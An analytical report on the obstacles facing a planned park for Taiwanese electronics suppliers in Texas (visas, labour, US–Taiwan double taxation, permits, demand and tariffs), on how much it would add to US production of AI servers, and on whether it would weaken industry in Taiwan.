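Visas, labour shortages, taxes and permits could slow suppliers' moves to the Texas park and make them more expensive. Weak demand is a greater danger, because a supplier must keep paying for its factory even when orders fall. Governments and industry groups have proposed remedies for most of these problems, but few have taken effect.

### Visas

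A new factory needs experienced people to install machines, start production and train local workers. A small Taiwanese supplier usually has those people only in Taiwan. These are its main options for sending them to the United States:

| Visa | Whom it suits | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| B-1, business visitor | Specialists who install or repair equipment that a foreign company has sold, or train Americans to do so | Short stays, no construction work and no regular factory job |
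| L-1, company transfer | Managers and staff with specialised knowledge | A year's earlier work for the company abroad, and a maximum stay of five or seven years |
| E-2, treaty investor | Managers and essential specialists | The company must already have committed a substantial investment |
| E-1, treaty trader | The same kinds of staff | More than half of the company's international trade must be between the US and Taiwan |
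| H-1B, specialist worker | Graduates in specialist jobs | 85,000 new visas a year for most employers, usually by lottery |

Taiwanese companies often use the E-2, L-1 and E-1, the immigration lawyer 陳啟耕 said in 三立新聞網's *美擬取消工作簽證「60天寬限期」！H-1B等8類受衝擊 影響對象一次看*.

The E-2 visa is probably the best fit for a small supplier. Taiwanese nationals can use it under a 1946 treaty that the United States kept in force after it ended diplomatic relations in 1979. An employee doesn't need to have worked for the company before and can extend the stay for as long as the business qualifies. But the employee must be Taiwanese, so a supplier could not use an E-2 to send a Malaysian engineer. The company also has to commit its money before it knows whether its staff will get visas.

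The L-1 visa favours large companies, which can obtain a blanket approval and then transfer staff without filing a separate petition for each person. To qualify, a company needs an established US office and either $25 million in annual US sales, 1,000 US workers or ten recent L-1 approvals. A newcomer with 50 employees would have to file for every engineer. Small South Korean suppliers already struggle to meet the L-1 requirements in Texas and Georgia, according to News Tomato's *장비는 미국으로…기술자는 비자 문턱에* (2026). They also have to arrange housing and medical insurance for the people they send.

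Taiwan has no H-1B quota of its own, so its engineers compete with applicants from the rest of the world. The United States reserves up to 5,400 similar visas a year for Singapore and 1,400 for Chile, and offers Australians 10,500 under another category. Taiwanese engineers do better if they want to stay permanently, because the United States counts Taiwan separately from mainland China when it limits green cards by country of birth.

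Waiting times for US visas are uncertain. Hong Kong China News Agency's *台企赴美投資遭遇雙重課稅成本飆升難題* (2026) reports an average wait of six months for work visas at the American Institute in Taiwan. The agency is close to Beijing, which opposes closer ties between Taiwan and Washington, so the figure needs confirmation. *Visa Barriers Are Undermining US Industrial Competitiveness* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, reports interview waits of up to 15 months for B-1 visas and 14.5 months for L-1B specialist visas. Those are the longest waits worldwide, so they do not show how long a Taiwanese applicant would wait.

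#### The Georgia raid

On 4 September 2025, US immigration officers detained 475 people at the construction site of a Hyundai–LG battery plant near Savannah, Georgia. More than 300 were South Koreans, many of whom worked for subcontractors. US officials said they were working illegally, and that some had entered as business visitors or without a visa under the visa waiver programme. Lawyers for some of the workers said their clients were installing equipment, which the rules allow.

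Most of the South Koreans flew home about a week later, and Hyundai expected the plant to open at least two to three months late. The raid showed that a large foreign investor could lose much of its installation team in a day, even on a project American politicians had welcomed. The Texas park would have many small employers, each with its own contractors, so the organisers would find it harder to check every worker's immigration status.

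Later that month, US officials confirmed to South Korea that its companies could use B-1 visas and the visa waiver to send people to install, service and repair equipment. The US embassy in Seoul has since opened a desk for South Korean investors. Taiwanese citizens can also use the waiver and the B-1, but neither would let a supplier's own engineers stay to run a production line.

Other changes have made hiring from abroad harder. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visa petitions for workers outside the country, initially for one year. The Center for Global Development, a research organisation, argued that the fee contradicted his call for foreign experts to train Americans. A year later his administration was considering ending the grace period of up to 60 days that lets many foreign workers stay after losing a job. Without it, an engineer whose employer closed its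 Texas plant might have to leave immediately.

ITIF wants Congress to create a visa for experts who set up factories and train workers, but none exists yet. Kung has offered to help suppliers with visas, but American officials would still decide each application. TEEMA's Mexican plans may have an advantage here. *TEEMA advances Mexico science park plan* (Tu, 2026) reports that officials in the state of Sonora have offered visa support.

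### Labour

A shortage of skilled construction workers could delay the park. *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (Karsten and Koslosky, 2026) links delays and cost overruns at chip projects in Arizona and Ohio to shortages of skilled tradespeople, particularly electricians and pipefitters with cleanroom experience. A server chassis factory needs few such specialists, but a chemical plant needs pipefitters and would have to compete for them with Terafab and any TSMC fab in Texas.

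The median American electrician earned about $62,000 in 2024, and pay in Texas was somewhat lower. Contractors on urgent projects may have to offer much more. Immigrants make up about two-fifths of the state's construction workers, so stricter immigration enforcement could leave fewer builders available.

Factory staff can take a long time to train. In a 2023 government survey cited by Karsten and Koslosky, chip companies said engineers new to the industry typically needed one to two years of extra training. Workers who assemble power supplies or metal frames should need less. Keeping staff may be harder than training them. In TechNews's *親身體驗三件事！家登邱銘乾揭露赴美投資舉步維艱真相* (2026), the chairman of Gudeng, which makes wafer pods, complained of unstable staffing in the United States. Losing a trained technician hurts a small firm more than a large one, because the small firm may have nobody else who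 can do the job.

Automation reduces the labor needed for repetitive work. The four lines that Sysgration installed in Plano for $30 million need 16 workers in total, instead of 80 to 120. If each worker costs $70,000 a year, the lines save between $4.5 million and $7.3 million a year and would pay for themselves in about four to seven years, before maintenance and interest. The supplier still needs technicians to repair the machines, and automation does little for construction or for products that change often.

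Karsten and Koslosky recommend that colleges and employers share training facilities, because most colleges cannot afford chipmaking equipment. So far, no college has publicly agreed to train workers for the Texas park.

### Tax on profits sent home

The United States has tax treaties or similar arrangements with more than 60 jurisdictions. Taiwan is its largest trading partner without one. The United States can therefore tax the profit of a Taiwanese company's American subsidiary, then tax it again when the subsidiary sends it home as a dividend. Taiwan may also tax the dividend.

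Suppose a Texas subsidiary earns $1 million and pays everything left after federal tax to its Taiwanese parent. The table compares today's rules with *H.R. 33*, the double-tax relief bill before Congress. It excludes state tax and assumes that the parent wholly owns the subsidiary and meets the bill's other conditions.

| | Today | Under H.R. 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit before tax | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
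| US corporate tax, 21 percent | $210,000 | $210,000 |
| Dividend before withholding tax | $790,000 | $790,000 |
| US withholding tax on the dividend | $237,000 (30 percent) | $79,000 (10 percent) |
| Taiwanese tax after credit | $0 | $79,000 |
| Parent keeps | $553,000 | $632,000 |

Taiwan taxes the dividend at 20 percent, or $158,000, but gives the parent credit for the American withholding tax, which currently reduces the Taiwanese tax to zero. H.R. 33 would cut the American tax by $158,000, but Taiwan would then collect $79,000, so the parent would keep only half of the reduction. Taiwan would still give the parent no credit for the subsidiary's $210,000 of corporate tax.

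A supplier that reinvests its profits in Texas pays no tax on dividends, so the dividend tax relief in H.R. 33 would matter little to a new factory with no profits to send home. The bill's wage provisions could help sooner. Taiwanese engineers on short US assignments generally owe US tax on their pay for work there unless they stay no more than 90 days and earn no more than $3,000. The bill would exempt many of them as long as their foreign employer pays their wages and they remain non-residents for tax.

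Some companies try to reduce the tax by investing through a country that has a US treaty. PwC Taiwan's *供應鏈重組下 台商須掌握赴美投資與營運布局關鍵* (2026) warns that treaty rules can deny these companies the benefit, and that Taiwan's own rules on foreign subsidiaries can create another tax bill. A small supplier would have to pay advisers to find out whether the arrangement would work.

H.R. 33, a bill to relieve US-Taiwan double taxation, passed the House by 423 votes to 1 on 15 January 2025. The Senate referred it to the Finance Committee the next day, and LegiScan's *United States-Taiwan Expedited Double-Tax Relief Act* (2025) lists no later action. In January 2026, the tax committees of both chambers reportedly tried to add the tax relief to a spending package, but congressional leaders refused, according to EY's *Report on recent US international tax developments* (2026). Hong Kong China News Agency reported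 that Taiwan's foreign ministry said in July that a senator opposed all tax bills. The ministry thought supporters might have to wait for a larger bill in the next Congress.

TEEMA and 12 other business groups are still asking the Senate to vote on double-tax relief this year, in a letter of 17 November included in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Urges Senate Passage of U.S.–Taiwan Double Tax Relief This Year* (2026). If the Senate does not act before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and the House will have to pass a new one. Even if the tax relief became law, it would not take full effect until Taiwan gave American taxpayers the same benefits, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Summary of the United States-Taiwan Expedited Double-Tax Relief Act*.

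### Permits

A developer and its tenants would need approvals from several levels of government. The times below are approximate legal limits or official targets, and most are counted only from when the application is complete.

| Approval | Who decides | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Plan to divide the land into plots | City or county | 30 days |
| Building permit | City | 45 days for a decision or an explanation of the delay |
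| Standard air permit for a smaller factory | State | About 45 days |
| Individual air permit | State | About nine months |
| Air permit for a major source of pollution | State, under federal rules | About a year |
| Filling a small area of wetland | US Army Corps of Engineers | 45 to 60 days |
| Filling a larger area of wetland | US Army Corps of Engineers | Four months or more, and sometimes over a year |

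A company that assembles connectors might need only the local approvals and a simple air permit. A chassis maker with a large paint line could need an individual air permit, because paint gives off chemicals that help form ozone. Houston and Dallas–Fort Worth exceed the federal ozone limit, so a factory there can count as a major source at lower emissions than in Brazos County. Some chemical makers would also need federal approval for their products.

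Wetlands could delay the whole park, particularly on the flat land around Houston. A quicker type of federal permit generally covers the loss of no more than half an acre of wetland. A developer that found a larger wetland after buying the site would have to redesign the park or wait for a slower individual permit.

Texas has tried to speed up local decisions. Since 2023, if a city or county misses a deadline by 15 days, the developer can use a qualified outside reviewer for many applications. Houston also has no conventional zoning, which removes one common approval. But a site without sewers would still need them built, and Sysgration's 12-month wait in Plano concerned its sewage system.

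TEEMA's planned single office for dealing with local government does not exist in Texas yet. The Ministry of Economic Affairs has signed a memorandum with TEEMA on overseas industrial clusters and runs investment centres in Dallas and Phoenix, according to its statement *經濟部感謝美行政部門鼓勵各州及企業擴大對臺經貿投資與全方位合作* (2026). The centres can advise suppliers but cannot issue permits. In the same statement, the ministry welcomed a letter in which three US departments encouraged state governors to expand trade and investment with Taiwan.

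### Demand

AI hardware makers currently have more orders than they can fill. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said the company could meet only about 70 percent of demand, Ehsan reported in October. According to the Taipei Times, the chip industry association SEMI forecasts that global chip revenue will grow from $1 trillion in 2026 to $2 trillion by 2030, which is about 19 percent a year. But a tenant that opened a factory in 2028 might still be repaying its loans in the late 2030s, years after that forecast ends.

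Suppose a supplier sells $30 million of cooling parts a year and has $6 million left after materials, wages and other running costs. From that it pays $1.6 million a year in rent and about $2.85 million a year on a $20 million loan, repaid over ten years at 7 percent interest. If running costs fall in line with sales, the supplier could lose about 26 percent of its orders and still just cover the rent and the loan. In practice a smaller drop would bring it to that point, since it could not dismiss trained workers every time orders dipped. A loan guarantee would not bring in new customers to replace the lost orders.

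A tenant could also lose orders even if the overall market grew. Nvidia introduces new AI systems about once a year, and a different cooling design can make a part obsolete. Foxconn and other assemblers have plants in Mexico and could move work there. A chassis maker might find other buyers for its metalworking, but a firm with tools built for one customer's design would have fewer choices.

Tariffs are another risk, because a Texas plant may be competitive only while tariffs on imports are high enough. If a part costs $112 to make in Texas and $100 to import before duty, the Texas part is $3 cheaper at a 15 percent tariff but $2 more expensive at 10 percent. In October Kung said Taiwan could only wait to see how Washington would tax chips, according to ETTV America's *德州鐵票倉告急 川普拉票再提台灣晶片* (2026).

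Tariff exemptions for finished servers could matter as much as duties on parts. The Taiwanese commentary *台美301關稅《避免雙重課稅協定》（ADTA）與投資誘因的連動進展* (陳, 2026) puts the tariff on AI servers at zero. If that exemption lasts, assemblers can import complete machines duty-free and will have less reason to build servers in Texas with local parts.

Long-term purchase contracts would be the most direct protection for tenants, but TEEMA has announced none.

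#### Foxconn's project in Wisconsin

Foxconn has scaled back a large American project before. In July 2017 it announced a $10 billion factory in Wisconsin that would make LCD panels and create up to 13,000 jobs. The state offered tax incentives worth about $3 billion. Foxconn later dropped its plan to make large panels and considered several other products for the site. By the end of 2020 it had created 579 jobs that qualified for state credits.

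| | Investment | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Plan in 2017 | $10 billion | 13,000 |
| Achieved by the end of 2020 | $266 million | 579 |
| Revised contract in 2021 | $672 million | 1,454 |

Wisconsin's revised contract with Foxconn kept 11 percent of the planned jobs and less than 7 percent of the planned investment. It also cut the maximum state tax credits to $80 million. The state avoided paying most of the original subsidy because it gave credits only for jobs and investment that Foxconn delivered. Local governments had less protection because they had already spent heavily on land, roads and water pipes, though Foxconn had guaranteed a minimum taxable value for the site. Microsoft has since bought much of the land for data centres. Foxconn now makes data-centre equipment in Wisconsin, and in November 2025 it pledged to invest about $570 million more and create nearly 1,400 jobs.

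One advantage of the Texas park is that Foxconn and Wistron already make AI equipment in the state. It would also have many tenants, so the project could survive if one company changed its plans. But several tenants could depend on the same customer, and Foxconn has not guaranteed that it will buy from them. A Texas county could limit its risk by paying for infrastructure in stages, as tenants commit to building factories.

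### Signs to watch

The first dates for judging the plan's progress are the end of 2026, when Kung hoped to settle the American sites, and 3 January 2027, when the tax bill lapses. Washington is due to set Taiwan's general tariff rate soon afterwards.

| Obstacle | Sign that it is easing | Sign that it is worsening |
|---|---|---|
| Visas | Washington creates a visa for factory specialists or opens a desk for Taiwanese investors | Officers raid another foreign-built plant, or the 60-day grace period ends |
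| Labour | A Texas college agrees to train workers for the park's tenants | Builders raise their bids as Terafab and other large projects start |
| Tax | The Senate passes H.R. 33 and Taiwan grants matching benefits | Congress ends without a vote |
| Permits | TEEMA names a site and applies for drainage, sewage and wetland approvals | The site turns out to have large wetlands or no spare sewer capacity |
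| Demand | Server makers sign multi-year contracts with tenants | Cloud companies cut spending on data centres, or assemblers move Texas work to Mexico |
| Tariffs | Washington sets lasting duties on imported parts | Imported servers and parts gain broad exemptions after suppliers have built factories |

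## How much would the park add to US production of chips and AI servers?

The Texas park would probably raise American production of server parts such as chassis, cables and cooling equipment. It would add very little chip production, because most of its tenants would supply chipmakers rather than make chips. Its effect on the number of finished AI servers would depend on which parts were scarce when it opened. In late 2026 the worst shortage was in memory chips, which small suppliers do not make.

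### The park beside TSMC's investment

TSMC puts its planned American investment at $265 billion, while the White House puts it at $365 billion. The discrepancy arose at a ceremony in Phoenix on 4 December 2026, when TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said the company was investing an additional $100 billion and President Trump added it to the existing total. TSMC later explained that Wei had meant the $100 billion he announced in July, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026). A White House official still stood by $365 billion. *川普喊3650億 台積電：仍2650億* (黃, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had twice used the lower figure on stage before Trump corrected him. The lower figure is the better one because it comes from the company that would spend the money.

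| Compared with | Amount | $4 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC's own total for the US | $265 billion | 1.5 percent |
| The White House's total | $365 billion | 1.1 percent |
| TSMC's own total without machines (rough estimate) | $100 billion | 4 percent |
| TSMC's possible project in Brazos County, Texas | $22.6 billion | 18 percent |
| Nvidia's data-centre sales in one quarter | $107.6 billion | 3.7 percent |

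The first two percentages probably make the park look too small. TSMC's total includes the machines in its fabs, which are the largest expense. In the Brazos filing, tools and equipment account for about $14 billion of the $22.6 billion. If the Arizona money is split the same way, about $100 billion of the $265 billion will go to everything except tools and equipment. If the park's $4 billion is what a developer would spend on land, utilities and buildings, with tenants bringing their own machines, it would be 4 percent of that $100 billion. But if the ministry's price range already includes the tenants' equipment, 1.5 percent is the fairer figure.

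The park could also add less than its cost suggests, because some tenants would have come to the United States anyway. King Slide, Delta and Lite-On all chose Texas without a park. If 100 factories opened in the park and 40 of them would have opened elsewhere in the state, the park would have added 60.

Investment is also a poor guide to how much a customer needs a product. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that the cooling parts in a rack of 72 Nvidia GB300 processors were worth about $50,000. That is less than 2 percent of the rack's price of roughly $3 million, but the rack cannot run without cooling.

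### What held back AI hardware in late 2026

Demand for Nvidia's data-centre products has grown fast. The company reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier, and says it could have sold more.

The widely repeated 70 percent figure for Nvidia is probably its expected growth rate, not the share of demand it can meet. Ehsan's report on the park and an article by Chen (2026), *Nvidia demand nearly doubles as supply meets only 70%*, give it as the share of demand. Martin (2026), in *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*, quotes the chief financial officer, Colette Kress, who told analysts in August that Nvidia expected to grow about 70 percent in its next financial year because supply was limited, while customers' forecasts pointed to "our growth doubling". Martin takes this to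 mean that revenue could double. Hsiao (2026), in *Nvidia caps its own growth at 70%*, also treats the 70 percent as a growth rate limited by supply.

On Martin's reading, Nvidia could meet about 85 percent of demand. Analysts expected Nvidia's revenue to be about $411 billion in the current financial year. Growth of 70 percent would bring that to $699 billion and doubling would bring it to $822 billion, a difference of $123 billion, or about 30 times the cost of the Texas park.

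Kress said on 1 December that demand still exceeded supply, although she now expected revenue to grow about 75 percent in fiscal 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang's Return* (2026).

Memory was the largest constraint that Nvidia named in August. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips. Only Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make it in large quantities. Kress said memory prices had risen more than Nvidia expected and would rise further the following year. She attributed much of the shortage to the AI boom.

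The evidence on advanced packaging is weaker. AsiaAI.FYI's *Nvidia's Supply Constraints* (2026), a short digest of a Taiwanese report, names packaging and memory as the two limits on Nvidia's growth. TSMC's decision in July to expand packaging as well as chipmaking in Arizona fits that account. Nvidia's Jensen Huang blamed no single supplier and said they were all working as hard as they could.

More server parts from Texas would not help a data centre that lacks electricity or is waiting for a transformer. In November 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that a lack of powered data-centre space could leave the company with AI chips it could not plug in. The research firm Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large power transformer at 128 weeks in the second quarter of that year.

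| Limit | What would ease it | What the park could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | New memory fabs and stacking plants | Almost nothing |
| Advanced packaging | New plants run by TSMC or specialists such as Amkor | Materials, spare parts and repairs |
| Advanced chips | New fabs | Chemicals, spare parts and repairs |
| Server parts | More factories for cooling, power supplies, connectors and chassis | New production, which is the park's main purpose |
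| Power for data centres | More transformers, power stations and grid connections | Little, unless tenants make electrical equipment |

#### When an extra parts factory leads to more servers

A server plant can build only as many racks as its scarcest part allows. Suppose a plant in Houston receives enough processors each month for 1,000 racks, memory for 850 and cooling parts for 800, so it builds 800 racks. If a cooling supplier opens in the park and the plant can then get cooling parts for 1,000 racks, output rises to 850, where memory becomes the limit. At $3 million a rack, the 50 extra racks are worth $150 million a month, far more than the cooling parts in them.

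If the plant had started with cooling parts for 900 racks, the new factory would have added no racks. The memory shortage would still have limited the plant to 850, so the United States would have produced more cooling parts but the same number of servers.

The second case is closer to what Nvidia described in August, because the company's main constraint was memory. A park that opened in 2028 would face different shortages, and memory makers are also adding capacity. The park would be most likely to raise server output if memory became plentiful while small parts stayed scarce.

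### One server's route from wafer to data centre

An AI server with a Blackwell processor, the generation before Nvidia's newest, can go through its first and last stages of production in the United States. The stages in between mostly happen in Asia.

TSMC's Phoenix site makes the wafers for some of these processors. When TSMC and Nvidia presented the first Blackwell wafer from Phoenix in October 2025, it still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging. TSMC joins the processor to high-bandwidth memory at that stage, and most of the memory comes from South Korea. The packaged processor then goes to Texas, where plants such as Wistron's and Foxconn's build it into boards and racks.

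| Stage | Main locations in 2026 | Planned in the United States | Possible role for the park's tenants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making blank wafers | Mostly Asia, with some production in Sherman, Texas | Expansion by GlobalWafers | Unlikely |
| Making processors | Taiwan and Phoenix | More fabs in Phoenix, and perhaps Texas | Supplying chemicals and spare parts |
| Making high-bandwidth memory | Mostly South Korea | Micron chips from Idaho and SK Hynix stacking in Indiana | None |
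| Advanced packaging | Mostly Taiwan | TSMC and Amkor plants in Arizona | Supplying materials and spare parts |
| Making circuit boards, connectors and small components | Mostly Asia | A few projects | Making them |
| Making power, cooling and metal parts | Mostly Asia and Mexico | Delta and Lite-On plants in Texas | Making them |
| Filling boards and building racks | Texas, Mexico and Asia | More lines in Texas | Selling parts to the assemblers |
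| Installing the server | At the data centre | Not applicable | None |

The park would mainly add US production of circuit boards, connectors, power and cooling equipment, and metal parts. Processors made in the US would still be shipped across the Pacific for packaging and then back, until plants in Arizona can package them.

New US capacity for packaging chips and stacking memory may not arrive until about 2028. Amkor broke ground on a packaging campus in Peoria, near Phoenix, in October 2025 and planned to start production in early 2028. SK Hynix aimed to start stacking memory in Indiana later that year. According to 黃, TSMC plans about ten fabs, two advanced packaging plants and a research centre in Arizona.

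Phoenix is also a step behind Taiwan in chipmaking. Nvidia's newest systems, named Vera Rubin, had begun shipping by November 2026. Their processors use TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which the company planned to introduce in Arizona in the second half of 2027. (A smaller number generally means a newer process with more transistors in the same area.)

Trump said the fifth Phoenix fab, on which construction started in December, would be the first anywhere to make 1.4-nanometre chips, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Says TSMC’s Planned Arizona Investment Will Reach $365 Billion* (2026). That is doubtful, because TSMC plans to start producing those chips in 2028. Its first Arizona fab took more than three years to go from the start of construction to volume production, so at the same pace the new one would get there in 2030.

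### Would local supply be faster, cheaper or safer?

#### Delivery

Local production would shorten delivery of heavy parts, but it would do little about the longest waits for servers. A container takes roughly five weeks to get from a factory in Taiwan to one in Texas, while some of Nvidia's sales partners told Martin that customers were waiting as long as a year for systems.

Stocks of finished systems can affect delivery times more than distance does. One partner said Dell and MSI were quoting 12 to 16 weeks, while Supermicro could ship certain models in about two weeks because it had risked ordering them in advance. An assembler could similarly guard against delays by storing Asian-made connectors in a Texas warehouse, which would cost much less than building a connector factory.

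Shipping by sea also ties up only a modest amount of money. A supplier that ships $30 million of parts a year has about $2.9 million of goods in transit if the trip takes five weeks. At 7 percent interest, financing those goods costs about $200,000 a year, or 0.7 percent of sales. The larger benefit of being close is that engineers can fix a fault or change a design in days. With a five-week voyage, several more batches may already be on the way when a customer finds a fault in the first.

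#### Tariffs

A tenant would pay no import duty on its finished parts, but it would still pay duty on imported materials. At a 15 percent rate, an importer pays $15 on a finished part worth $100. A tenant that imports $60 of metal and components to make the same part pays $9. That is 40 percent less, so the tenant would still bear most of any tariff increase. Buying American materials would reduce the duty further, though they may cost more.

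#### A crisis in the Taiwan Strait

China claims Taiwan as its territory, and a blockade or war could cut the island's exports. Until plants in Arizona can package AI processors in large numbers, the park would protect American server production from such a disruption only briefly.

If a Texas server plant had six weeks' stock of packaged processors and two weeks' stock of connectors from Taiwan, it would close two weeks after shipments stopped. A connector factory in the park could keep it running for four more weeks, until the processors ran out, provided that the factory had enough materials of its own. Many tenants would probably import some of their materials from Taiwan and rely on engineers at their parent companies there.

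The same connector factory would be much more useful once packaging plants are running in Arizona. The United States could then make and package some processors itself, and a lack of Taiwanese connectors could be what stops production. Memory from South Korea would still have to cross the Pacific, and a wider war could disrupt those routes too.

The park would help more with smaller disruptions, such as port strikes. In October 2024, a strike closed container terminals along the Gulf and East coasts, including Houston's, for three days. A longer strike would delay imported racks and cooling pipes, which are heavy and expensive to send by air, though processors could still arrive by plane.

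#### Cost

Making chips in the United States adds less to their cost than many people expected. In July 2025 Lisa Su, chief executive of the chip designer AMD, said that chips from TSMC's Arizona fab would cost 5 to 20 percent more than those from Taiwan. Earlier that year Dan Hutcheson, an analyst at TechInsights, estimated that processing a wafer in Arizona cost less than 10 percent more. Most of a wafer's cost comes from machines, which are priced much the same everywhere, so high American wages have a limited effect.

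Makers of cables, metal frames and cooling parts use more labour for each dollar of sales, so they probably face a larger cost gap. Sysgration's costs in Plano support this, at about twice what they would have been in Mexico.

Server buyers might barely notice if parts from Texas cost more. If the $50,000 of cooling parts in a $3 million rack cost twice as much, the rack would cost less than 2 percent more. Nvidia could afford to help pay the difference, since its gross margin in the October quarter was about 75 percent. But the difference would determine whether the cooling supplier's factory made money. Buyers may pay more for local parts while parts are scarce, but they'll have less reason to once Asian factories catch up with demand.

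### Washington's case and its critics

The US government presents supplier investment as a way to complete the chip industry it is bringing to Arizona. The Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment*, from July 2026, credits the January trade deal for TSMC's expansion. The department also expects the deal to bring "other critical elements of the semiconductor supply chain" to the United States. In the same statement, TSMC's Wei attributed the investment to strong demand from American customers and said it would help develop local suppliers.

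EconoTimes' *Trump breaks ground on TSMC chipmaking expansion in Arizona* (2026) reports a White House claim that TSMC's project will create more than 100,000 direct jobs. Wei gives a lower total of 78,000, made up of 40,000 construction jobs, 18,000 jobs at TSMC and 20,000 indirect jobs. The park's tenants could account for some of the indirect jobs if they sold to TSMC, so adding a separate total for the park could count the same workers twice.

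TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, made the best-known case against the policy on a Brookings Institution podcast in April 2022. He said that chips cost about 50 percent more to make in the United States, and that without a war, the effort to expand production there would be expensive and futile. If there were a war, he said, the United States would have more than chips to worry about. Su's and Hutcheson's figures suggest that he overestimated the extra cost, at least for TSMC's Arizona fab. Chang was speaking before the AI boom, which has given chipmakers a commercial reason to build in several countries.

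His objection applies better to the park's tenants than to TSMC. A fab is difficult to replace in a crisis, but American manufacturers could probably learn to make metal racks within months. The strategic case is therefore weakest for chassis and racks, the products that suit Texas best. It is stronger for high-purity chemicals, spare parts for chipmaking machines and packaging materials, because fabs can rarely switch suppliers quickly. Samsung and Texas Instruments could buy some of those products in Texas, but TSMC's advanced American fabs are all in Arizona.

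## Would the park weaken industry in Taiwan?

The Texas park alone is unlikely to weaken Taiwanese industry much, because it is small and many of its tenants would make parts that other countries can also make. But it is part of a larger dispute about how much of its electronics industry Taiwan can build in the United States before losing jobs, skills and a reason for other countries to protect it. The government says companies are expanding abroad while keeping their most valuable work in Taiwan.

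### The fear of hollowing out

Critics in Taiwan call the danger "hollowing out". The *Economic Daily News*, a Taiwanese business newspaper, argued in an editorial that the island's strength comes from closely packed companies, engineers who build up experience locally, and a complete chain from chip design to packaging and testing. It warned that Taiwan could shrink into a parts supplier that others control if core manufacturing left on a large scale. China News Service's *台积电拟扩大在美投资 舆论忧先进制程加速外移* (2026) relays the editorial. The agency belongs to the Chinese state and has a motive to select gloomy commentary, but that doesn't affect whether the editorial's argument is sound.

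Losing engineers to Texas could lead more of the industry to leave Taiwan. If a chemical maker sends its best engineers to Texas, a fab in Hsinchu may wait longer for help when a batch goes wrong. The fab then has less reason to stay close to its remaining suppliers, and they have less reason to stay in Hsinchu.

The opposition has focused on TSMC. On 22 July 2026 Lu Yu-ling, a legislator from the Kuomintang (KMT), the largest opposition party, asked Kung Ming-hsin whether officials had reviewed TSMC's latest $100 billion pledge and whether the company had applied, according to 三立新聞網's *台積電加碼赴美惹「掏空台灣」疑慮！龔明鑫掛「這1」保證*. TSMC needs government approval to put large sums into its American subsidiary. By early July it had approval for $44 billion, according to Global Times' *Taiwan island’s DPP authorities assists US in seizing the island’s competitive industries* (2026). That is about 17 percent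 of the $265 billion TSMC plans to invest. The government can therefore still influence much of the plan, although TSMC could pay for part of it with money its American business earns or borrows.

### The silicon shield

The "silicon shield" is the idea that the world's need for Taiwanese chips helps deter a Chinese attack. It assumes that China would badly damage its own economy by cutting off the supply, and that the United States would defend the island to protect its own. American export controls have already weakened the first assumption by restricting China's access to the most advanced chips made in Taiwan.

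American fabs could weaken the United States' incentive to protect Taiwan. If it could make its own advanced chips, it would lose less in a war over Taiwan and might do less to prevent one. For now, its dependence remains high. Taiwan accounts for more than 90 percent of advanced chip production, according to *Taiwan's president praises TSMC's $165 billion pledge to build semiconductor foundries* (Bodeen, 2025). In December 2026, the New York Times reported that American technology companies still relied heavily on Taiwan despite the Arizona fabs, according to 三立新聞網.

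Nobody can measure how much protection the chips provide. The United States supported Taiwan for decades before TSMC existed, and it has military and political reasons to keep doing so. China's leaders might decide that control of the island is worth an economic crisis.

### Why suppliers are different from fabs

The United States still depends on Taiwan if a fab in Arizona needs Taiwanese materials, parts and engineers. Moving the suppliers to the United States as well would reduce that dependence.

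| Location of the fab | Location of its suppliers | Effect of a blockade of Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Mostly Taiwan | Chip exports stop |
| United States | Partly Taiwan | The fab stops when its stocks run out |
| United States | United States and other countries | The fab can keep running |

American fabs may still depend on Taiwan after most of their suppliers have opened plants in Texas. Suppose a fab buys 20 essential products that only Taiwanese factories make. If 19 of the suppliers open plants in Texas, a blockade would still stop the fab once it ran out of the twentieth product. Taiwan's economy could therefore suffer gradually as each supplier moved production, while the silicon shield could weaken all at once when the last one moved.

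American fabs buy most of their equipment and materials from American, European and Japanese companies. Taiwanese suppliers matter most where a fab has approved only one source, as with Kuang Ming's sulphuric acid for TSMC's most advanced chips. A Texas factory that made such a chemical could affect Taiwan's silicon shield, but one that made server racks hardly would.

*從緯創德州廠到台美供應鏈* (鄒志中, 2026), a Taiwanese commentary on Wistron's Fort Worth plant, argues that Taiwan's advantage lies in a network of suppliers, engineers and science parks that took 40 years to build. On this view, the United States could not copy the network quickly even with heavy spending, and would still need Taiwanese know-how. This is a good reason not to worry about one factory, but it is less reassuring about supplier parks, which are meant to move part of the network together.

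### Would suppliers expand or relocate?

The government says Taiwanese companies would expand. A week before the Texas announcement, Kung said these companies were no longer investing abroad just to cut production costs and wanted to be close to the market in the United States, according to 台灣大紀元's *經長：台商為貼近市場赴美投資 盼未來10年能定義市場*. Young Liu also describes the TEEMA parks as a way for small firms to enter overseas markets, the Taipei Times reported.

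Taiwan's experience in China shows why critics doubt such assurances. Taiwanese companies moved laptop assembly there for cheap labour, and by the mid-2000s made nearly all their laptops in China. They kept their headquarters and much of the design work in Taiwan, but the factory jobs did not come back.

Suppliers would not save money by moving production to Texas. A supplier whose costs are higher there has little reason to close its Taiwanese factory and serve Asia from Texas. The production at risk is mainly what it now makes in Taiwan for export to the United States.

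Suppose a supplier makes 100 units a year in Taiwan, 40 of them for American customers. The effect of a Texas factory depends on how its American orders change:

| Situation | Made in Taiwan | Made in Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 0 |
| It opens in Texas, and American orders stay at 40 | 60 | 40 |
| It opens in Texas, and American orders double to 80 | 100 | 40 |
| It stays at home, and a rival takes its American orders | 60 | 0 |
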